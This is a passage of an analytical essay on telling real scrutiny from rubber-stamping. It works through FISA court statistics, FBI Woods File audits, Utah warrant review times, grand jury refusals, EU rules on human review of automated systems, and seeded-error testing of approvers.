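If the surveillance is worth ten times what the application costs, the government should file any application with more than a 10% chance of approval. A government that did this would be turned down quite often, unless nearly all its possible applications were either hopeless or certain to succeed. In a footnote, Clarke says that if a good application had an 80% chance and a very good one had a 90% chance, he would expect the government to file many that were merely good, which would lower the approval rate.

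His answer is that the government learns the judge's preliminary view before the final filing. Suppose it has 100 draft applications, each with an 80% chance of approval. Without a preview, it files them all and wins about 80. With a reliable preview, it learns which 80 or so will succeed, files only those, and wins every time. The approval rate rises from 80% to 100%, even though the judge applies the same standard.

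Now suppose a much laxer judge would accept 99 of the 100 drafts. The government files those 99 and again wins every time. The approval rate for final applications therefore mostly measures how reliable the preview is. It would be close to 100% both for a strict judge who gave clear hints and for a judge who would sign anything. For the same reason, Clarke warns reformers that a court that satisfied its fiercest critics might still approve nearly every application.

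Clarke doesn't show that the court is strict, or claim to. He explains the approval rate partly by saying that the government holds back applications the court would refuse, which assumes that the court would refuse them. He is also unimpressed by the judges' public defenses of the court, some of which he calls "awkwardly self-congratulatory or simply wrong". He concludes that people should argue about what the court approves instead of how often it approves.

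### Ordinary wiretaps

If Clarke is right, other courts that hear only the government should have lopsided records too, and they do. Police who want to wiretap a suspect in an ordinary criminal case apply to a judge under a 1968 statute. Between 1968 and 2012, state and federal agencies made 50,419 of these requests, and judges approved 99.93%. Walton reports that judges declined to authorize five of 13,593 requests between 2008 and 2012. Clarke also looks at "sneak and peek" warrants, which let the police search a place and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2008, judges approved 760 of 763 applications for them.

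Critics could object that those judges may also be rubber stamps. Clarke calls this objection credible, but he thinks it changes the subject from the FISA court to one-sided proceedings in general. Critics should then explain why the FISA court deserves special blame.

That is a fair demand for consistency, but it doesn't help us decide whether any of these judges would refuse a bad application. The comparison would show that near-total approval is compatible with real scrutiny only if we had independent evidence that wiretap judges catch bad requests. Their approval rate can't be that evidence, for the reasons Clarke himself gives.

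The two kinds of court might also have similar approval rates for different reasons. When the police wiretap a drug dealer, they usually want to use the recordings at trial, where the defendant can ask a judge to exclude them, so the police have some reason to be careful even if the judge who authorized the wiretap would have approved any application. The target of a FISA order rarely gets that chance. Chin thinks the differences between the two kinds of case make the analogy imperfect, if not misleading.

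The comparison is more useful against some rival explanations of the FISA court's record. James Carr, a former judge of the court, attributed its approval rate to the low standard the government has to meet. Clarke replies that approval rates should then be lower where the standard is higher. An applicant for a sneak-and-peek warrant has to justify both the search and the delay in telling the owner, and judges still approve 99.6% of applications. Other commentators have pointed out that Republican presidents had appointed most FISA judges. But the judges who rule on ordinary wiretaps are politically much more mixed, and they also approve nearly every application.

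Carr may still be right that FISA's standard is low, despite Clarke's reply. If applicants adapt to whatever the standard is, their success rate will be close to 100% whether it is low or high, so we can't tell which it is from the approval rate.

Clarke also found two *ex parte* procedures with lower approval rates. Connecticut courts approved 90% of such requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013, and the US patent office has granted 92% of requests to re-examine a patent since 1981. The restraining order figure fits the selection argument well, since most people who request one have presumably never done so before and can't predict the court's decision as well as the Justice Department can. It fits equally well with the theory that judges trust officials more than private citizens.

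### When control and neglect look the same

Political scientists faced the same problem in studying the US Congress, which gives regulatory agencies a great deal of power but seldom holds hearings about how they use it. Many scholars concluded that the agencies were out of control and that Congress had abdicated. Weingast and Moran pointed out in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that hearings would also be rare if Congress firmly controlled the agencies. An agency that expects punishment for disobedience will obey, so the more effective the threat, the less reason Congress has to hold hearings.

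If complete control and complete neglect would both produce few hearings, counting hearings can't tell us which one exists. Weingast and Moran therefore asked whether an agency's behavior followed the wishes of the politicians who oversaw it, which it should do under control but not under neglect.

Weingast and Moran tested this on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which many people in the late 1970s regarded as the classic runaway agency. They measured what its Senate overseers wanted by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives each senator. From 1964 to 1976, the higher the ratings of the Senate subcommittee's members, the larger the share of cases the FTC brought under newer consumer laws such as the Truth-in-Lending Act, and the smaller the share it brought under an older law that protected small businesses. The subcommittee then lost nearly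 all its senior members after the 1976 election. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's average fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the new members held angry hearings and began to curb the agency. Weingast and Moran interpreted the episode as a new committee reversing the old one's policies, which the FTC had been following faithfully.

Their statistical version of the argument, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), drew criticism, and they replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the 1983 paper, reports that the statistics had serious problems and that the two redid them with a colleague. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, object more broadly that scholars who assume Congress is central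 overlook the power of the president and the bureaucracy. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State*, however, finds that oversight hearings do change what agencies do, and attributes their effect to an implicit threat of legislation. This gives some support to the idea that a threat can work, but it doesn't show that agencies generally behave when Congress is silent.

The logical point holds whatever one thinks about the FTC, and it also applies to the FISA court. We would see no refusals if the government feared the court, but also if it had nothing to fear. A test like Weingast and Moran's would check whether the government's applications change when the court's standards do. For example, if a new presiding judge insisted on better evidence that a target uses a particular phone, the next year's drafts should contain more of it. Outsiders can't run this test because the applications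 are secret, but they can at least find out what happens to the drafts.

### Counting the drafts

The 99.97% approval rate comes from the Attorney General's reports to Congress, which cover only final applications. Walton complained in 2013 that these statistics leave out the many applications that the government alters, or never files, after hearing that a judge would not approve them. Since a 2015 change in the law, the courts have published their own count, which also covers the draft stage.

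The two counts of the court's decisions for 2025 differ widely. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. Of these, 250 involved electronic surveillance, and the court approved it in all 250 but modified the proposed orders in eight. The same document gives the courts' own figures, which start from 257 proposed applications. By that count, the court granted 157 of the orders as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three applications in full.

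The three applications that separate the courts' count of 257 from the Justice Department's 254 are probably the three that the courts counted as denied. The courts count an application as denied if the government decides not to file a final version after learning that the judge would not grant it. The Justice Department leaves such applications out of its count.

The Administrative Office's report for 2024 breaks its total of 352 down by type. Of these, 308 were applications that correspond in type to the 257 in 2025, and the court had decided all but one of the 308 by the end of 2024.

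| Electronic surveillance and physical searches, courts' own count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 307 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

The court changed or refused about 26% of these requests in 2024 and 39% in 2025. It may have become stricter, or the government's drafts may have become worse.

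The argument about rubber-stamping depends heavily on which count is used, because the court can't have caught more bad requests than it refused. Eleven denials in 33,900 requests is a rejection rate of 0.03%, so if 1% of those requests had been bad, the court could have caught only about 3% of the bad ones. In the courts' own count for 2025, outright denials alone are 1.2% of the total, so if 1% of those drafts were bad, the court could have caught all of them. We can't tell from these figures whether it did, but the old argument that it couldn't have no longer works.

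The court's judges have given their own figures. Walton (2013) reported in October that 24.4% of the matters submitted over the previous three months had ended in substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021, told a privacy conference in March 2026 that the court requires changes to "about 20 percent" of applications before approving them (MLex, 2026).

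These numbers can't be read as a trend because they count different things. Walton counted changes to the information the government supplied as well as changes to what the court authorized. The Administrative Office counts a modification only if the proposed order changed. If a judge finds the evidence too thin and the government returns with more facts, the application is recorded as "granted" as long as the order stays the same. The newer statistics therefore leave out some of the court's most important work, since a judge who takes the probable cause standard seriously should demand more evidence when it is needed.

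### What a modification proves

A substantive modification, such as shortening the surveillance period or removing one of the targets, is good evidence that somebody at the court read the draft. Boasberg said that judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a certain computer. If he and Walton are describing the court accurately, it isn't a rubber stamp in the sense of approving applications without looking at them.

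It is harder to say how many bad applications the court stopped, because the Administrative Office counts very different changes as substantive modifications. These include shortening the surveillance, changing the description of a target, changing the rules for handling information about Americans, and adding a reporting requirement. A judge may add a reporting requirement to a sound application to monitor the surveillance, and would have approved it without one if the government had objected. The office counts that change the same as a modification that may have saved an innocent person from surveillance.

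The partial denials are stronger evidence, because in these cases the judge refused specific targets, places or methods in a request while approving others. There were 15 partial denials in each of the last two years.

Walton cautioned that the 24.4% was an attempt to measure the results of informal conversations, and that it could be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2013) welcomed the figure as significant data, but told CIO, a technology magazine, that it was "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was pushing back on. He also said he doubted the pushback was as forceful as one might like.

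A high modification rate could even result from bargaining. If the government expects judges to trim its requests, it can ask for more than it needs. The court would then modify many applications, and the government would still get everything it wanted. There is no public evidence that the Justice Department does this, but the statistics would look much the same if it did.

The court staff's conversations with the government are just as ambiguous. Walton wrote that staff lawyers talk to the government every day and meet its lawyers anywhere from once or twice a month to two or three times a week. He presented this as part of a thorough review, but Texas Public Radio (2013) remarked that one could also accuse the court of working "hand in glove" with the lawyers who make the requests. Regular contact lets the staff ask hard questions, but it may also lead them to see things from the government's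 side.

How the government responds to a judge's questions matters most. When a judge asks how the FBI knows that the target uses the computer, an agent can find out or just write a more confident sentence, and the application will look better to the judge either way.

### Facts the judge cannot check

A FISA application can be bad in two ways. It may describe the facts correctly but fail to establish probable cause, which a careful judge can find by reading the application. Or it may establish probable cause on paper by stating things that aren't true.

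Direct evidence shows that the court sometimes catches the first kind. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which released a redacted version of the opinion (ODNI 2025). The court had appointed an outside adviser because the case raised new questions of law. The court concluded that the government had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, each of the facilities the government wanted to monitor. The judge could reach that conclusion by comparing the application with the statute.

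The second kind is much harder to detect. Suppose an application states that the target met a foreign intelligence officer in Vienna in May, and the case for probable cause depends on this meeting. The application is sound if the meeting happened, but bad if an agent confused two men with the same name. The judge reads the same sentence in both cases and has the same reasons to believe it, so she is equally likely to refuse, however carefully she reads. For errors that leave no trace in the application, her detection rate therefore equals the rate at which she rejects sound applications.

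A FISA judge can sometimes catch a false statement. It may contradict something else in the file, and she can ask for more information or call a hearing, where an agency official appears as a witness to the facts. But questioning the official may not help if he believes the false statement himself. In practice, the court relies on the government's declaration that the facts are right.

The FBI has its own procedure for checking the facts in its applications to the court. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications, and in 2001 the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures. The agent in charge of a case must keep a "Woods File" containing a supporting document for every factual statement in the application. A supervisor reviews the file, and both sign a form confirming that each statement is accurate and supported.

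Four different FISA judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a foreign-policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, one on the first application and the others on three renewals. In 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found basic errors in all four applications, including omissions of information in Page's favor. Chin thinks the errors would probably never have come to light without the political uproar over the investigation. Four approvals add little protection beyond the first if all four judges rely on the same agency for the facts.

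The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General then checked whether the Page case was unusual and published the results in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications for surveillance or searches of Americans that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The FBI couldn't find the original Woods File for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or didn't clearly support. These 25 applications averaged about 20 such problems each, and one had about 65.

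The FBI and the Justice Department then did their own review and notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. They judged four of these material, meaning relevant to the decision about probable cause. One application stated that the target had expressed support for an organization, but left out evidence that he had done so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Another stated that the target supported a particular group, when the evidence showed support for a cause. The third error concerned how recently a target had used a financial account, and the fourth was a missing statement about an informant's reliability. The auditors found another 209 statements whose support was missing from the Woods File, though the FBI later located it elsewhere.

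The Justice Department told the court that none of the 209 errors, including the four material ones, affected the finding of probable cause. If so, the judges were right to approve all 29 applications despite the errors. Many of the errors do seem minor. Forty-two were wrong dates, and one application quoted a religious passage in full where the target had posted only the reference. But the department also classed an error as immaterial when an application stated that a target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern and the file showed that he had been on a different continent.

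That reassurance is limited, because the department was judging its own applications and the Inspector General took no position on which errors mattered. The sample was also small. Even if 10% of all approved applications were bad, a random sample of 29 would include none of them about one time in twenty, so finding none doesn't rule out a rate that high. The auditors also chose these 29 by judgment, not at random, so the calculation is only a rough guide to the 3,399 applications of this type that the FBI had in those five years.

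After the auditors' first findings, the FBI inventoried its Woods Files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. For at least 183 of them, or roughly 2.6%, the file was missing, destroyed or incomplete. Nobody could readily check those applications against the record the FBI was supposed to keep, though they were not necessarily false.

The audit is poor evidence of how diligent the judges were, because they had not seen the files. It is better evidence about the FBI's supervisors, who are also approvers because one of them is supposed to sign the form before an application goes forward. Unlike the judges, they were supposed to check each statement against its supporting document, and a careful check should have exposed many of these problems. The Inspector General found that the files generally contained no evidence of how thorough the supervisors had been, and concluded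 that the errors raised serious questions about their review. We can't calculate the supervisors' detection rate, because we don't know how many mistakes they caught and corrected before signing.

A judge who can't check the facts depends on these supervisors to check them, much as the treasurer depended on her bookkeeper. When they sign without checking, the judge can't make up for it by reading the law carefully.

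Even a perfect Woods File can't reveal what the agent left out of an application, because it contains support only for what the application states. The auditors didn't look for omissions, which were among the worst problems in the Page case. Chin proposes a permanent special advocate who would argue against the government in the FISA court and audit applications after approval. To find omissions, the advocate would have to read what else the FBI knew about the target, as well as the Woods File.

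## Audits of rejection rates, review times and approved cases

Search warrants in ordinary criminal cases leave a fuller public record than FISA orders, and Utah's record is unusually detailed. A Utah police officer applies for a warrant by submitting a sworn statement of the facts, called an affidavit, through an online form. The judge on call gets an alert, opens the affidavit, and clicks a thumbs-up to approve the warrant or a thumbs-down to refuse it. The software records to the second when the judge opened the affidavit and when the judge decided. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers made to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

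Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. These figures exclude applications that officers withdrew. Counting withdrawals as failures lowers the rates to 90% and 97%.

The eventual rate matters because officers can resubmit refused applications. Often the officer adds a missing fact, and the refusal has worked as intended. But an officer can also resubmit a bad application until a judge signs it, and one Utah application was submitted seventeen times. If each judge independently catches 80% of bad applications, an officer willing to try three judges will get a bad one approved about 49% of the time, because all three will refuse it only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

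An auditor can learn more from such records by comparing judges with one another, timing their reviews, having someone else reread what they approved, or watching what happens when the applications get worse.

### Comparing approvers

Within a single Utah district, some judges approve nearly every application while colleagues approve fewer than 80%. If they receive similar applications, somebody is making mistakes. Suppose judge A refuses 20% of a set of applications and judge B would refuse none of them. They disagree about a fifth of the set, and in each of those cases one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%. In general,

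error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ difference between their refusal rates.

An auditor can work this out without deciding which applications were bad, but it doesn't identify the judge at fault. A may be catching bad applications that B misses, or refusing sound ones. Equal refusal rates wouldn't clear either judge, because two judges who each refuse 5% may refuse entirely different applications. The inequality also assumes that every application has one right answer, but probable cause leaves some room for judgment.

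Comparing judges' refusal rates works best when a court assigns cases at random. Utah's judges take turns on call for a week to a month at a time, and court administrators told the researchers that assignment is far from random. Several officers described waiting for a more favorable judge to come on duty before submitting an application. If officers do this with their weakest applications, lenient judges receive weaker applications than strict judges, and the difference in their refusal rates understates how much their standards differ.

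Utah's records also don't name the judge who refused an application. De Figueiredo and colleagues attributed each refusal to the judge on call, and left out two of the state's eight districts because they couldn't reconstruct the schedule. When a backup judge refused an application, this method made the judge on call look stricter than she was. Small samples add some noise too, because the comparison includes judges with little more than 30 decisions, and a judge who refuses 7% of applications on average has about an 11% chance of approving 30 in a row.

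De Figueiredo and colleagues regard the variation between judges as evidence that the average judge isn't a rubber stamp, since rubber stamps would all approve everything. They are suspicious of the judges who do approve everything, because most of their colleagues reject at least 4% or 5% of applications. This suspicion is reasonable if the judges receive similar applications. The variation is weaker evidence about the average judge, because a judge who rejected applications at random would also add to it.

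The researchers also found that judges who had been prosecutors were less likely than other judges to approve an application, after adjusting for the district and the time of day. They had expected the opposite. A person's protection from a bad search therefore seems to depend partly on which judge is on duty that week.

### What a three-minute review shows

Half of the reviews took three minutes and three seconds or less, and about one in ten took no more than a minute. The Utah judiciary disputes the study. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), the judiciary said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It also said its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

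An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. Nine reviews of three minutes each and one of 93 minutes would produce both. The mean in the researchers' own data was almost 23 minutes. One application had a recorded review time of 126 days, presumably without anyone reading it, and this alone added more than five minutes to the mean for all 33,465 applications. When the researchers removed the 17 reviews that lasted longer than 60 hours, the mean fell to nine minutes. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) reported the same pattern in a single year of records, with a mean of about eight minutes even though judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three. KSL added to the confusion in the dispute by reporting the study's median as an average.

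The median and the shortest review times are more informative here than the mean. If a judge spends two hours on one warrant application and signs another after 20 seconds, the mean is about an hour, but the long review does nothing to protect the person named in the second warrant.

The complaint about inaccurate data could be more serious, but the statement that KSL quoted didn't identify the inaccuracies. The study mentions one possibility. Some judges said the software had logged them out during a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, though they admit that restarts probably wouldn't have been visible in their version of the data.

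A judge would have to read about 350 words a minute to finish the median approved affidavit (979 words) in the median approval time (2 minutes 50 seconds). Adults typically read nonfiction at 238 words a minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. But only about half of a typical affidavit describes the facts of the case, and the rest is mostly standard wording and the officer's account of his qualifications. The median length of the factual part is 465 words, which an ordinary reader could finish in two minutes.

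The researchers also report that the length of an affidavit and the time a judge spent on it were almost uncorrelated. The coefficient was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo told UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests a perfunctory reading. The coefficient is a poor guide, however, because a few enormous values can swamp it, just as they can distort a mean. Even without the 17 longest reviews, one approval took 43 hours. The medians for different kinds of crime are less vulnerable to such values, and they show that judges generally did spend longer on longer affidavits:

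| Suspected crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time (min:sec) | Length divided by time (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drug | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The study's own regression supports the same conclusion. After adjusting for other factors, it associates every extra 600 words with about one more minute of review.

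Judges have offered innocent explanations for the quick approvals. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah judges should prove they are really reading search warrants, critics say* (2019), Judge Todd Shaughnessy said an officer may have discussed the case with the judge by telephone beforehand. A single investigation can also produce as many as 70 affidavits that differ by a sentence or two, and requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are simple. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no record of the telephone calls, but they checked the other two explanations. Excluding the drunk-driving cases raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, and excluding affidavits that closely resembled another one lowered it slightly.

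The fastest approvals are harder to reconcile with careful review. The researchers examined 1,863 applications that judges approved in a minute or less, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as the rest, and the median review lasted 43 seconds. To read just the facts in that time, a judge would have to read about 600 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a page for a particular word. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime "no-knock" search, in which the police enter without announcing themselves. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument.

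Review times can show that an approver did not read something, but not that she did. If a tenth of applications get too little time for anyone to read the facts, the judge can't detect much more than 90% of flaws in the facts. The detection rate could be far lower, because a judge can keep a document open for ten minutes while thinking about something else. The 90% limit also holds only if the recorded time includes all the time the judge spent on the case, which it doesn't if the officer telephoned first. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that a compulsory minimum time would help, because officers would wait longer and judges might read no more than before.

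Judges also took a median of about seven minutes to refuse an application and about three to approve one. This is surprising because a judge can refuse as soon as she finds one required element missing but has to check all of them before approving. The researchers think judges start out expecting to approve and slow down only if something looks wrong. Judges have to give a reason when they refuse, which may account for part of the difference.

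### Reading the approved cases again

Michael Drechsel, an assistant state court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that review time was the wrong thing to measure. He said the important question was whether judges were approving searches without probable cause, and that the courts had seen no evidence of this.

The courts weren't well placed to catch warrants that should have been rejected. A defendant can ask a judge to rule that a warrant was invalid, but Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had received two such motions in six years. Steve Burton, who led the state's association of criminal defense lawyers, said it was often not worth asking a judge to declare that a colleague had been wrong. He worried more about people whose homes the police search without finding anything. They are never charged, so they never get to challenge the warrant.

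A more direct way to answer Drechsel's question is to draw approved cases at random and have somebody else judge them. De Figueiredo and colleagues did this with 231 approved applications. They report that, as they expected, most were justified and a few were not. In one case, the police had stopped a car and found a stolen gun under the passenger seat. They asked for DNA samples from both people in the car without explaining what the DNA would prove, and the judge approved. In another, an officer had good evidence that someone using a particular internet connection had shared child pornography, and he got permission to search everybody who lived in the house.

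The researchers then read 40 of the one-minute approvals, also chosen at random. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant named no owner or address, so as written, it would have let the police take such a phone from anyone.

These examples show that bad applications get through, but the study doesn't report how many of the 231 were bad. Even an exact count wouldn't be enough to calculate the detection rate, which also depends on how many refusals were correct. Suppose that judges refuse 70 of 1,000 applications, and that rereading a sample of the 930 approvals suggests 5% were bad, or about 47. If all 70 refusals were correct, the judges caught 70 of 117 bad applications, or 60%. If only 35 were correct, they caught 35 of 82, or 43%. An auditor therefore has to reread refusals too, but nobody can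 do this in Utah because the courts told the researchers that they keep no refused applications, and the police system deletes its copies within weeks or months.

Rereading also assumes that the second reader is right. Experts can disagree about probable cause, and they may judge differently if they know how a case turned out. De Figueiredo and colleagues knew that a judge had approved every application they read, and that judges had approved each of the 40 in under a minute. They also read the officers' reports of what they had seized. A stricter audit would mix approvals with refusals, hide the verdict, the review time and the results of the search, and have two readers judge each file separately. Their rate of disagreement would show how reliable the audit is. If they disagree about 5% of the files, the audit cannot reliably show that judges were wrong in 3% of cases.

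When bad approvals are rare, a random sample may miss them. If 0.5% of approvals are bad, a sample of 231 has about a 31% chance of containing none. An auditor can improve the odds of finding one by sampling more of the cases where errors seem most likely, such as very quick approvals and approvals by judges who never refuse, and then giving those cases less weight when estimating the overall rate.

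A second reader who sees only the affidavit is also no more able than a FISA judge to catch a false statement. De Figueiredo and colleagues note that officers lied to obtain the warrant for the 2020 raid in which Louisville police killed Breonna Taylor. To find lies, an auditor has to compare the affidavit with the underlying evidence, as the Justice Department's Inspector General did with the FBI's files.

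### When the proposals get worse

Sometimes an auditor can watch how an approver reacts to a change in the quality of proposals. If the base rate of bad proposals rises by Δ*b* while the approver's habits stay the same, the rejection rate changes by

Δ*b* × (*d* − *f*).

The rejection rate therefore rises only if the approver rejects bad proposals more often than sound ones. It would not change if the approver accepted everything or rejected proposals at random.

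Federal grand juries in the United States may be an example. Prosecutors normally need a grand jury's agreement to try someone for a serious federal crime. A grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, and at least 12 must find probable cause to indict, or formally charge, the suspect. Sol Wachtler, once New York's chief judge, said a prosecutor could get a grand jury to "indict a ham sandwich". According to Lawfare, the hearing is secret, only the government presents evidence, and the jurors may rely on hearsay.

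Official statistics seemed to bear him out. Figures for four years appear in Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Miami Herald, a legal alert by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), and Davis Vanguard's *Federal Grand Juries Defy ‘Rubber Stamp’ Reputation* (2026):

| Year | Recorded refusals | Reported alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 23 | 68,413 criminal cases commenced |
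| 2010 | 11 | about 162,000 cases prosecuted |
| 2013 | 5 | 196,969 criminal matters concluded |
| 2016 | 6 | about 55,000 people indicted |

These rows can't show a trend, because the right-hand column counts something different each year. The Miami Herald describes the 162,000 in the 2010 row as cases prosecuted, but Lawfare calls them proposed indictments. The Herald's description is more likely to be right. According to Techdirt's *Welcome To The Resistance… Grand Juries?*, federal prosecutors concluded more than 155,000 prosecutions in 2016, almost three times the number of people whom grand juries indicted that year. Many federal cases never go before a grand jury, since minor charges don't require one. The 2016 row gives the most sensible comparison, with about one refusal for every 9,000 people indicted.

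The count of refusals may also be too low. Techdirt describes the six refusals in 2016 as cases that prosecutors dropped, giving the grand jury's refusal as their reason. If prosecutors tried again and succeeded, or settled for a lesser charge, the first refusal may not appear in the statistics.

A later alert from Ballard Spahr (2026) attributes the low numbers to selection, much as Clarke does for the FISA court. Federal prosecutors declined 22% to 26% of the cases that investigators referred to them between 2020 and 2023, so grand juries saw only the cases that passed this screening. The explanation has the same limit as Clarke's, because refusals would be just as rare if the jurors had paid no attention.

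In 2025 grand juries began to refuse indictments more often. President Trump ordered a surge of federal agents into Washington, DC, that August, and within weeks grand jurors there had refused to indict at least seven times in five cases, according to Rapid City Post's *More rebukes for prosecutors*. Grand juries elsewhere turned down charges against New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and the Pew Research Center reports that charges against six Democratic members of Congress were also turned down. John E. Jones III, a federal judge for almost 20 years, couldn't recall a single refusal in that time, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

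The size of the increase is unknown. The government stopped publishing the figures after 2016, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers complains in its *Case Tracker* that reporting of refusals has been opaque and inconsistent. Washington's seven refusals in a few weeks exceed the six recorded for the whole country in 2016, but they came from only five cases. If prosecutors then filed lesser charges in those cases, the old method of counting might have recorded none of the refusals. Bloomberg Law reported in July 2026 that courts have begun tracking refusals themselves.

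It is also unclear why grand juries refused. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, gave The Washington Times two explanations. Many experienced prosecutors had resigned or lost their jobs, which would make the cases worse. Citizens had also lost trust in the prosecutors, which could lead jurors to refuse even sound cases. Either change could raise the refusal rate by about the same amount. Suppose jurors refuse half of all bad cases and no sound ones. If the share of bad cases rises from 0.02% to 2%, the refusal rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. The rate would also rise to about 1% if the share of bad cases stayed at 0.02% but distrustful jurors started refusing 1% of sound cases.

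NACDL reports a striking number of trial acquittals of people accused of assaulting or obstructing immigration agents, which is some evidence for the first explanation. Those jurors had also heard the defense, so their verdicts suggest that some of the cases were weak. But a trial jury applies a much higher standard than probable cause, and its members come from the same public that may have lost trust in prosecutors. A better test is whether the grand juries that refused these cases kept indicting people in ordinary drug and gun cases. If they did, a general unwillingness to indict can't be the explanation.

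A former grand juror, writing for Marquette University Law School, recalls that the group voted to indict whenever the government had evidence on each element of the crime. Some members were skeptical of the police, but the votes against almost never came near the 12 needed to block an indictment. It sounds like the group applied a low standard and would have noticed a missing element, though this is one person's memory of one grand jury.

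The refusals show that decades of near-total approval did not rule out an ability to refuse, but they don't establish that the grand juries of 2010 would have refused the same cases, or what share of bad cases grand juries catch now.

### What the law asks of human reviewers

Regulators face the same problem when an organization says a person reviews its software's decisions. Britain's rule on fully automated decisions derives from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018 also rule out token reviewers and call for organizations to record how far people are involved and at what stage. Neither Article 22 nor the guidelines require anyone to measure how often reviewers agree with the software.

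Agreement rates played a part in a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The bank formally made each lending decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The ruling is a sensible way to decide who is responsible, but it doesn't test the bankers' judgment.

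British law has used the phrase "meaningful human involvement" since an amendment in 2025. The ICO's advice on override logs, sampling and mystery shopping comes closest to requiring the tests described here, but it sets no maximum agreement rate for reviewers.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The developer must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), override its output and stop it. A person with all these abilities could still approve everything. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to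 keep logs, which could supply the data for an audit, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate agreement rates or test the overseers.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

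### The trouble with rejection quotas

An organization that worries about rubber-stamping might set a target rejection rate, but if the target is higher than the share of proposals that are bad, approvers can meet it only by rejecting some sound ones. For example, if 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad and the target is 5%, an approver has to reject 50 proposals, and at least 40 of them will be sound, however good her judgment is.

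An approver can also meet a rejection target without stopping any proposals, for example by sending them back for a missing date and approving them an hour later. In Utah, about 70% of the warrant applications that failed on first submission eventually succeeded. Some of those refusals surely led officers to supply evidence they should have included, but a count of refusals doesn't distinguish these from the trivial ones.

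Auditors can avoid this mistake by examining which proposals an approver refused. This usually takes little time because there are few refusals to reread. Suppose ten of the 1,000 proposals are bad. One approver refuses five proposals, all of them bad, and another refuses 50, of which five are bad. Both catch 50% of the bad proposals, but only the second meets the 5% target, because she also refuses 45 sound proposals.

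## How a seeded-error test is designed and read

In a seeded-error test, the tester writes the bad proposals. An auditor who studies real decisions has to rely on whatever bad proposals came in, and judge afterwards which ones were bad. Suppose the charity wants to know whether its treasurer would notice an invented supplier. Over a few months it slips 30 invoices from invented suppliers into her pile, and she refuses 24 of them. Her detection rate for these invoices is 80%. The charity can measure this without knowing how common fraud is, and even if fear of her has stopped real fraudsters from submitting invoices. Nobody can dispute that the 30 invoices were bad, since the tester made the suppliers up.

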